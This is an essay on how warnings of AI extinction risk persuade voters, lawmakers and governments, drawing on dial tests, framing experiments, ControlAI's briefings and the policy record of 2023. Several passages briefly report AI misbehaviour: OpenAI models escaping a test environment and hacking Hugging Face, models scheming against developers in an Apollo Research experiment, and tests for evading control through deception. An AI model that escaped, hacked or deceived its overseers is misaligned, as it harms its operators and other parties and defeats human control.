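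The most direct evidence on the incidents comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In late July, Engagious played conservative and liberal groups a script citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

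This was not a controlled experiment. The script changed in other ways between rounds, different groups heard it, and Engagious did not report the number of participants or the size of the effect. But the pattern resembles what happened with bioterrorism in 2001, when an event persuaded people whom experts had failed to reach. The result also suggests that the low scores for extinction in earlier tests could be out of date. Researchers could check this by repeating those tests with a real incident in the message.

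Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to the individual measures. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for safety tests without first persuading voters that AI could end humanity.

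## Do politicians, officials and executives respond differently?

Warnings about jobs or the environment make the public more willing to act than warnings about extinction do, but leaders might react differently. A minister has staff to check a claim and is used to planning for unlikely disasters, but also has an election to win and many other problems. Researchers have shown that wording affects politicians about as much as it affects other people, and that several kinds of message about AI can interest legislators. None of their experiments compared a warning of extinction with a milder one. The closest evidence is a campaign group's account of its own meetings.

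### The disease problem in parliament

In 2014 political scientists gave Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to 154 members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. Some read about lives saved and others about deaths. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, concluded that politicians were at least as prone as citizens to the usual errors of judgement. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the estimated share of each group that chose the gamble over the certain option:

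| Group | Lives saved | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| All MPs | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Belgian MPs (82) | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Canadian MPs (43) | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Israeli MPs (29) | 53% | 69% | 16 points |

The wording changed the MPs' choices about as much as the citizens', and the four-point gap between them is well within the margin of error. The Israeli MPs seem less affected, but there were too few of them to be sure. Stressing accountability in the problem made no clear difference to how often MPs overall took the gamble.

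The following year the researchers asked 382 MPs about a loan programme that had failed to earn back the government's $500 million. Officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest, which 84 per cent of the MPs would have approved, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep funding a programme because of the money already spent on it. However, MPs were no keener to continue when the programme had lost more, so they may simply like approving programmes. Either explanation would make it harder for an adviser to persuade a government to abandon an AI strategy it has already paid for.

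Linde and Vis (2016), *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, found that Dutch MPs made the errors that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat smaller ones than other people. Some of the decisions in the experiment carried real rewards. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found framing effects among politicians, but they chose more rationally than students did. *In a League of Their Own* compared Dutch local politicians with students and found that the two groups decided in largely the same way.

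Linde and Vis also found that the MPs judged gains and losses more by votes than by policy. An MP might therefore see a safety law as a loss if it lost them votes, even if it made a catastrophe less likely.

The disease problem tests an equivalence frame, in which the same outcomes are described in different words, so these results are good evidence that political experience does not stop people from being influenced by wording. They can't be used to predict whether a minister would rather hear about extinction or unemployment, because those subjects differ in more than wording.

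### Stories, expertise and the race with China

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested messages that were closer to a real warning. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. They randomly varied whether each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and whether it stressed technological competition or ethics. According to The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

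Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Compared with background information alone, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Legislators were equally interested in ethics and competition. They were as willing to read about a wrongful arrest as about national advantage, which people who use the race frame often assume matters most to politicians.

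A click shows that a reader is curious, but not that they agree. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested messages on state legislators and found that stories, which advocates commonly rely on, could even undermine support for early childcare policies.

### What officials and executives already thought

A listener's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to an adviser's message. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023. They asked what effects the officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050.

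Most officials expected more surveillance (83 per cent), more misinformation (69 per cent) and more political polarisation (59 per cent). Nearly half expected fewer jobs in their area, while 62 per cent thought AI would be good for American innovation. They were least sure about international affairs, and 24 per cent said they did not know how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers.

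The policies they liked best dealt with familiar problems. Stricter data privacy rules had 80 per cent support, and retraining for workers had 76 per cent. A universal basic income was the only proposal that a majority opposed. Rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72 per cent support, and could appeal both to people worried about biased software and to people worried about loss of control.

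Between the two surveys, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and it rose more among Republicans (43 to 68 per cent) than among Democrats (75 to 84 per cent).

The public warnings of 2023 may not explain the change between the surveys, because ChatGPT and several rival products also came out in that time. The best-known warning, the statement on extinction signed by the heads of AI companies, appeared at the end of May, when the second survey was already under way. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences.

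These officials also had little reason to study the subject. Over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

At a Yale University summit in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, 42 per cent of the 119 chief executives polled said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The other 58 per cent said this could never happen. Most of the executives ran companies that bought AI rather than developed it, so they had less to gain from exaggerating its power. The poll did not compare different warnings, so it cannot show what persuaded the 42 per cent.

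### Forty-five minutes with a lawmaker

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) is a policy adviser's account of briefing more than 70 British lawmakers for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. The adviser openly told them about the risk of extinction. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

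The adviser estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing a speech. MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so they rarely had anyone to research AI. One staffer said ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

Lawmakers also had beliefs that made the danger hard to imagine. Some thought that an AI system could misbehave only if an engineer had programmed it to, or that it would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. One said that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for!"

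Briefings lasted about 45 minutes and varied, but the adviser had a preferred way of raising extinction. Simply saying that AI might kill everyone invited the question "How so?", which the adviser did not feel authoritative enough to answer convincingly. It worked better to hand lawmakers the 2023 statement and let them read the list of signatories, who included Nobel Prize winners and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers noticed Bill Gates on the list.

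The adviser then explained that these people were worried because developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and understand little of what goes on inside them. As evidence, the adviser cited an experiment by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their developers. The adviser also argued that bridges, drugs and aircraft have to pass safety tests before anyone uses them. Lawmakers also heard about a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release.

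Some lawmakers suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. The adviser replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up shares worth millions to do the same.

At the end, the adviser asked the lawmaker to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. One in three lawmakers signed the group's statement, although people had told the group that none would sign one so strongly worded. Party mattered less than whether a lawmaker had a technical background or had worked on regulation before.

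### How many have signed since

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, about 9 per cent of the British total. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. About three full-time staff had done the work in 16 months. The post discloses a conflict of interest, as its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

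They report that 48.5 per cent of lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate would produce only about 78 signatures from 160 meetings. Many of the 125 signatories therefore probably signed without a briefing or attended a meeting together with colleagues. The rise from one in three to about one in two could mean that the advisers had improved, or that signing felt safer once a hundred colleagues had done it.

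ControlAI has used the same approach abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. The group's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament. ControlAI later raised its total to more than 300 lawmakers in four countries.

### Why the signatures are not a test of framing

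ControlAI gave every lawmaker much the same message, so there is no comparison group that heard about jobs or cyberattacks instead. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) shows how misleading a campaigner's own count can be. In its experiment, a disabled veteran with good contacts in a southern American state's legislature briefed randomly chosen members on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to sponsor the bills than legislators he had not briefed.

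Without that comparison, the advocate could easily have taken credit for support that already existed. Emails from two other lobbyists to legislators in a northern state about college funding also had no detectable effect. But when a member of the legislature's own staff presented the same information about veterans' bills, support rose by about four percentage points. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. If British lawmakers are similar, who delivers a warning about AI may matter as much as whether it mentions extinction.

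The comparison is limited because American legislators already knew about veterans, while many of the British legislators had never heard the case for fearing superintelligence. ControlAI clearly caused many of the signatures, since hardly anyone would have signed without being asked. It is less clear that the briefings changed what lawmakers believed or how they would vote.

The lawmakers also selected themselves. ControlAI contacted them without an introduction and followed up persistently, but any who thought the subject absurd could ignore the emails, so those who agreed to spend 45 minutes on it were probably more open-minded about AI than the rest.

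Even for those who signed, it is hard to know which argument persuaded them. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction only to report that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, warns that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation. A lawmaker could have signed because of any of these points. Andrea describes the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) presents the campaign the same way.

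Signing is also a small commitment, since it obliges nobody to vote for a law, though lgonza calls it a demanding request because so few politicians anywhere had said such a thing in public. Most signatories are not ministers, and ministers hear far more from the industry. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

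More than 70 MPs and peers backed a more demanding request in September 2026, urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill for the ban and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual members rarely become law.

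Advisers had worried that lawmakers would never sign a statement about extinction, but more than a hundred have. The signatures disprove that worry even without a comparison group.

### How candid should an adviser be?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think advisers who fear extinction should tell officials so. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares criticises people who share this fear but talk instead about job losses, terrorism or data centres' water use because those subjects sound more respectable.

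Soares thinks it is dishonest to emphasize dangers one considers minor, and that officials will notice. An adviser who thinks deepfakes are a minor problem will tend to argue about them unconvincingly, and the official may conclude that the adviser is confused or hiding something. Soares also thinks the caution is unnecessary. He recalls dinners at which people who were worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of an AI that could improve itself and wipe out humanity within three years.

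Rules against deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and Soares doubts that governments will deal with such a complicated danger by accident. He adds that there may be no time to introduce officials to the subject gradually. He says softened messages have already backfired, but he gives no case that others could check.

How much this matters depends on the policy. A law requiring tests before release could help with both terrorism and loss of control, and Soares accepts that there is some overlap. But the policy he wants, an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would make little sense to an official who had heard only about terrorists. An adviser who wants safety tests therefore has less need to talk about extinction than one who wants a halt.

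The dinner story is weaker evidence, because officials who agree to talk to Soares are unlikely to be typical and he is more likely to remember the conversations that went well. But one reader's response to his book does support him. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical about extinction but still thought it prudent to guard against the worst outcomes.

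Other people who share the concern would mention extinction later in the conversation. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued against opening with it, and the researchers at Johns Hopkins recommended presenting moderate scenarios as well as the worst case. ControlAI's adviser took a middle position, naming extinction early but quoting famous scientists to do so. The adviser warned that talk of AI escaping its developers can seem abrupt to someone who does not know how the systems work, but also wrote that it helps nobody when people who believe in the risk conceal it. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to mention extinction and whom to quote.

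A candid warning can also damage trust later if it includes a date. If an adviser tells a minister in 2026 that superintelligence could kill everyone within three years, and nothing has happened by 2030, the minister may ignore the next warning, even if the adviser described only a possibility. Carl Sagan lost credibility this way after the Kuwaiti oil fires. Soares tries to avoid the problem by saying that the heads of AI companies expect systems better than human researchers in one to four years, and that he does not know them to be wrong. This is more careful than a forecast, but a busy listener could easily remember only the date.

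Like the race frame, the campaign statement's appeal to national security risks prompting a minister to try to build superintelligence before a rival does.

### A study that could decide it

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning lawmakers to different briefings. Adam Zelizer, one of Camp's co-authors, used a similar method in an earlier experiment. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he recalls briefing about 75 state legislators, each on four bills he had picked at random from 16.

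A study of AI briefings would divide lawmakers into four groups. The first would hear about extinction at the start, the second would hear about cyberattacks and jobs first and extinction towards the end, and the third would not hear about extinction at all. The fourth would get no briefing until the study was over. The same people would give every briefing and make the same request at the end. Researchers would assign the groups before sending invitations and mention each group's subject in its invitation, so they could see whether the word "extinction" made lawmakers refuse to meet.

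The study would need about 270 lawmakers, slightly fewer than ControlAI had briefed by March 2026. This assumes that a third of lawmakers would support a bill after one briefing and half would after another. With about 135 lawmakers in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Researchers would do better to count which lawmakers sponsored or voted for a specific bill, such as one requiring independent tests, than to count signatures on the campaign's own statement. They should also ask the lawmakers months later what danger the bill was meant to prevent. Soares's argument about policy would look weaker if those who had heard only about jobs supported the tests just as often, and much stronger if they supported retraining instead. Some briefings should come from parliamentary staff, since Camp and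 colleagues found that legislators trusted them more than they trusted lobbyists.

Such an experiment would be difficult to run because lawmakers talk to one another, and those given different briefings might compare them. Assigning whole legislatures or party groups to the same briefing would help, but it would require many more people. Advocates who consider it dishonest to leave out extinction might also refuse to give the softer briefing, and evidence that it worked better would not address their moral objection.

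To find out whether failed predictions reduce lawmakers' trust, researchers would have to follow the same lawmakers for years. Some briefings could include a date by which superintelligence might arrive, and others could describe the same danger without a date. If the date passed without superintelligence arriving, researchers could offer both groups another meeting and compare how many in each accepted.

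## Did the extinction warnings of 2023 change what governments did?

Governments reacted to warnings about AI faster in 2023 than in any earlier year. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union had agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm, Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test AI models, and President Joe Biden had ordered developers to report to the government.

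Some of this had causes other than the statement. Britain had already funded an AI taskforce, the European Union had begun writing its AI law before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT's sudden success gave every government a reason to act. The warnings seem to have had the most influence on how officials described the danger and how Britain spent its money, and much less on whether governments bound companies by law.

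### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one that first powered ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. An open letter dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs and perhaps replace humanity with "nonhuman minds". They warned of losing control of civilisation but did not use the word "extinction".

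More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, the best known being Elon Musk, but no lab paused. Few people at the leading labs signed, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, so the signatories were mostly asking other people to stop working.

The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. These proposals had more success, and within a year governments had taken up several of them in some form. Specialists had already discussed most of the ideas, so officials may not have got them from the letter, but anyone looking for a proposal that spring could find one there.

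### Twenty-two words about extinction

The second warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In a single sentence, the signatories called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

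Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could still sign it, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had admitted their fears only in private. An introduction to the statement, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduced, made the similar point that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

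The short text also left politicians free to quote it and choose any remedy or none. In Entman's terms, it defined a problem and called it important, but named no cause and proposed no remedy. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted licences for makers of the largest models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the organisers of the pause letter wanted companies to temporarily stop training more powerful models.

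Some readers objected to the comparison with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the comparison encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It proposed nuclear winter as a better model, because AI might do its damage through uncertain chains of disruption. Its examples were disinformation, polarisation and fake media, all of which had already begun.

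The sentence compares the risks only by how much priority they deserve, so the objection applies better to the press release, whose headline put AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Nuclear winter is a good comparison for damage that spreads from one system to another, but it fits a sudden loss of control less well. A minister who accepted that comparison would probably look for weak points in elections or the media, while one who thought of nuclear war might seek a treaty. Warnings of nuclear winter also have a poor record of persuading governments to act, as Carl Sagan found.

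### From "extinction" to "catastrophic harm"

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole one-sentence extinction warning to the European Parliament on 13 September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then asked for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, a global panel for AI like the one on climate change, and access for start-ups to Europe's supercomputers, which would speed up AI development. She had promised AI legislation before taking office in 2019, so the warning gave her a new argument for a law she already wanted.

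Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the sentence in full on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He talked about terrorists and criminals first, and described losing control of AI completely as the most unlikely and extreme case. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because many of the biggest developers were giving the warning.

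Sunak's speech is unusually direct evidence that the warning influenced a head of government. He repeated it word for word and said he took it seriously because of who had signed it. But his remedy was much milder than the warning might suggest. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. White House officials had also responded to an uncertain danger with research in 2016, though Sunak was willing to spend far more. In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for AI in medicine.

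A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he had pressed other countries beforehand to label AI capable of "catastrophic harm". In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration omits the words "extinction" and "existential" and the comparison with nuclear war.

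The softer wording may have been needed to secure agreement, since the United States, China and India all endorsed the text. The declaration also recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and accepts that each country may take its own approach. The governments promised to study the risks together and to meet again, neither of which required them to change any laws. AI companies agreed to let governments examine their systems early, although Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that the announcement lacked detail. In its report to Parliament, the UK government also took some credit for the safety policies that leading companies had published before the summit.

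### What Britain did with its £100 million

Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It also mentions a taskforce that already had £100 million. The statement therefore came too late to explain the money or why existential risk was on the prime minister's agenda.

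The statement may still have influenced the meeting. *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (Time, 2025) reports that, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement had not yet been published, and only a small group should have seen it. Sunak might have received an early copy, because the organisers had already shown the text to experts and companies. Or the two people, who spoke to Time more than a year later, might have confused two conversations.

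The taskforce's purpose changed more clearly than its budget. In the May announcement, the executives agreed to help the taskforce build up British AI and improve public services, with safety as a further task. Sunak then appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, two months after Hogarth had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay. By October Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

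Hogarth's appointment suggests how a warning can affect a government even if no one quotes it. Officials hire a person who believes the warning, and that person decides what the staff will work on. The institute's researchers tested whether models could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether the models could escape their creators' control. An office concerned only with economic growth or biased software would have little reason to run the last of these tests.

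By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three advanced systems that companies had not yet released. It had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it had no power to make companies cooperate, as officials had learned when they asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies considered the weights their most valuable property and expected other governments to demand the same access. The officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

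They settled for testing the models through an ordinary chat interface, on condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Time that such tests could find dangers but not rule them out. The institute often keeps its results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed what the testers found.

Britain went from official statements to a new institution with money and staff in under a year, which is very fast compared with how governments responded to warnings about nuclear winter or asteroids. It did not go on to make binding rules. Sunak's party lost the July 2024 election to Labour, which had promised such rules for the companies that build the most powerful models but had introduced none by January 2025.

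### An order in Washington and a law in Brussels

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Probably no existing model had reached that threshold. The order gave evading human control through deception as one example of a dangerous capability, which put the concern about loss of control into a document with legal force, though the order did not mention extinction.

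That concern took up a small part of a very long order, which also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and worker displacement. The American AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced the same week, had roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget. A later president could cancel the order without Congress's approval.

*AI Safety* (2024) describes the events of those weeks as seemingly coordinated action by governments and corporations, with little involvement from university researchers. A simpler explanation for the timing is that a summit gives officials a deadline. Vice President Kamala Harris could arrive in Britain with an order and an institute to announce, which helped show that the United States was not leaving the subject to Britain.

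The European Union took longer than other governments to regulate AI, but its rules went further. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, although Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as moving swiftly in response to the debates that followed the letter. The Act would regulate each use of AI, such as screening job applicants, according to its risk. In December 2022, also before the letter, EU governments agreed that the law should cover general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament added a requirement that companies selling such systems give information to the businesses building on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

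Negotiators added the duties for models with "systemic risk" in the final talks, which ended that December. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies that ignored them.

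In an explanatory passage on systemic risk, the Act repeats the Bletchley declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and attributes the concern to "international approaches". The phrase is too distinctive to be a coincidence, so European negotiators had evidently read the declaration, which came out a month before they finished, and used it to explain what the new duties were for. They might have included the duties anyway, because Parliament was already demanding rules for powerful models.

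| Text, in order of date | Description of the worst danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Extinction | None |
| Von der Leyen's address, 13 September | Extinction, by quotation | AI Act, expert panel, computing power for start-ups |
| Sunak's speech, 26 October | Extinction, by quotation, and loss of control | Testing institute, expert panel, no early regulation |
| US executive order, 30 October | Evading human control | Reports on large models and their test results |
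| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November | "Catastrophic" harm, issues of control | Joint research and more summits |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December | Systemic risk, including issues of control | Tests, incident reports and fines |

The strongest language appears in speeches, which are not legally binding, and the most cautious in texts that are. Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because a company can test whether a model deceives its operators but not whether it will cause extinction. Politicians could also quote the statement freely, whereas every word of a treaty or law had to be acceptable to people who might object.

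### Other reasons to act

The release of ChatGPT is the most serious rival explanation for what governments did. It came before both warnings, and governments noticed it. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) credits AI's rapid progress with driving the delegates to act. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). They had just read the extinction statement, and they were also only starting to consider what to do with chatbots.

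Probably neither cause would have been enough alone. Few journalists would have asked Hinton about extinction without ChatGPT, and officials might have treated ChatGPT as a problem of school essays and office jobs if they had not heard the warnings. According to a commentary republished by OODA Loop, public discussion went from chatbots writing funny sea shanties to human extinction in six months, and an extreme view became a mainstream talking point. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation explained the shift less favorably, saying that "ghost stories are contagious."

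Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain, which had left the European Union and would have no vote on the AI Act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes him saying in June that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", though he then declined to regulate. In October he told his audience that leading on safety would attract jobs and investment. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership. This ambition explains why Britain held a summit, but it explains less well why the summit dealt with loss of control. A host who wanted only publicity could have avoided that subject, which drew complaints about a "doom-laden focus".

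The companies also had direct access to leaders. Heads of AI companies met Biden and Harris at the White House that May, and Altman asked the Senate for regulation the same month, both before the statement came out. In July seven companies agreed with the White House on voluntary safety rules. A private conversation with an executive who controls the technology may well persuade a president more than a one-sentence public statement, but such conversations leave few records.

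People who feared an AI catastrophe were also working inside or alongside government. One adviser to the British taskforce was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher (Byline Times, 2023). When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to the foundation and shared a home with its executive director. In Washington, researchers at the RAND Corporation helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's order, Politico reported. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

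These connections make it hard to separate the influence of the framing from that of the people who promoted it, because a government that takes a warning seriously will naturally consult those who gave it. They do not prove that the advice was bad. Money also mattered, because without it fewer specialists would have had a draft rule ready when officials looked for one.

A film may also have added to Biden's concern about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a Mission: Impossible film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed meant that Biden was already concerned, so the film did not cause the order. But if a president can't say how much of his worry came from briefings and how much from a film, researchers will struggle to measure the effect of a one-sentence warning.

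The warnings did little to override economic interests in France, Germany and Italy. All three governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI. Within three weeks they were opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and asking for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which did not want the rules.

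Researchers could test the influence of the warnings more rigorously by counting how often officials mentioned extinction or loss of control in hearings and drafts, before and after 30 May 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* compares how three rival camps describe the future of AI, but it uses one text from each, none of them written by a government.

### Did the warnings serve the companies?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives publicise the danger of their product by warning that it could one day wipe out civilisation, whereas tobacco companies resisted regulation by insisting that scientists needed more evidence of harm. He argues that the warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and make AI companies seem to be the only ones able to control such powerful systems.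 Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down the danger of its reactors.

Kayser-Bril does not think a conspiracy is likely. Executives probably noticed that the story worked and repeated it, while politicians and journalists found it easier to grasp than statistical bias.

Some of the record fits this account. Musk signed the letter asking for a pause the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI, whose head signed the extinction statement, had argued to European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Sunak used the companies' warning as a reason to work with them, and his government's testers then depended on the companies' goodwill.

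Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kayser-Bril claims that American government documents from around 2016 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks, but the White House report of that year discussed extinction. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its hundreds of signatories, and writes that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules "a few seconds" after quoting it. She first asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and then described voluntary commitments in Europe as a measure until the law came into force.

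The final Act also undermines the claim that the warnings protected companies from regulation. It includes duties for the largest models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, when hardly any politician talked about extinction. If executives raised the subject to avoid rules, they failed in the one place where legislators were writing a comprehensive law.

The signatories also had different interests. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio and Stuart Russell were professors. Meta had as much reason as its competitors to want weak regulation, yet its AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous". Meta's position does support a narrower suspicion, that leading companies preferred the safety rules their rivals would find hardest to meet. Meta let outsiders download its models, so the licences Altman proposed would have hurt it, along with small companies that couldn't afford the paperwork.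 A company that preferred such rules could also sincerely fear a catastrophe.

### Did they crowd out present harms?

Within days of the extinction statement, critics responded with lists of harms that AI was already causing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* mentions biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and climate damage. Other criticism, such as AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus, and to the outsized resources that go to people who share Silicon Valley's ambitions.

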